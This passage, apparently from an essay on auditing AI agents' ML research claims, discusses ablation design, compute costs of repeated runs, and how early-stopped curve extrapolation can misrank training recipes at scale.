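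How thorough an ablation must be also depends on its purpose. The agent built by Nam and colleagues writes and runs ablations on its own program in every round to choose which block of code to improve next. This seems to work, since the agent won medals in 64% of its contests and the best alternative in 26%. A rough ranking is enough to steer a search, where an error wastes one round, but attributing a finished gain requires the four programs.

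Software should produce the list of differences from the two programs' printed settings, so that the list does not depend on the agent's description of its own work. A person, or a second agent that has not seen the first one's explanation, should then sort the list. Agents can cheaply do the tedious work of writing the switches, running the four programs and repeating the runs with fresh seeds.

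### Runs too large to repeat

The largest training runs are done once. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for their biggest run and 16,000 for each test that removed one component. Running four programs with three seeds each at the smaller size would take 192,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as the biggest run. Their work was an academic and industrial study of a model far smaller than the leading ones.

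An auditor can save some compute by stopping runs early and extrapolating. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each removal run, and the curves closely predicted the next 8,000. Extrapolation works only for recipes that train stably. Some options they tried went wrong beyond about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and a shorter audit would not have shown it.

The usual answer is to run the audit on a smaller model or for less time, and the usual reply is that the results may not transfer. That reply has evidence behind it. Khatri and colleagues report that methods which look better at small budgets can be worse at large ones. Smaller batches, for instance, led early in training and then levelled off lower. Their curve has the form

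$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the point where half of the total gain has arrived and $B$ the steepness. Take two invented recipes that both start at 0.20 with a steepness of 1.5. One has a ceiling of 0.55 and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 hours. The other has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 3,000. After 2,000 hours the first leads by 0.46 to 0.34, and after 16,000 the second leads by 0.58 to 0.54. An audit that stopped at 2,000 hours would call the better recipe harmful.

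How much this matters depends on the scale at which the agent tested its claim. Agents mostly work on small models and short runs because they need quick scores, and a claim from a small run can be audited at the same size without asking whether it transfers. If the loss added one point in the small run, that is no reason to expect eight points at scale. It might still help at scale, as the 32-bit format did on the larger model, but that claim would need its own evidence.

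Before a change goes into a very large run, two small audits at different sizes are more informative than one. If the details' share of the gain stays the same when the model or the budget grows fourfold, extrapolating it further is reasonable, though hardly safe. If the share shifts, the team at least knows which switches to watch. It can keep the old setting available in the large run and log the quantities that differed among the four programs at small scale, so that it notices a departure from the expected pattern early enough to intervene.
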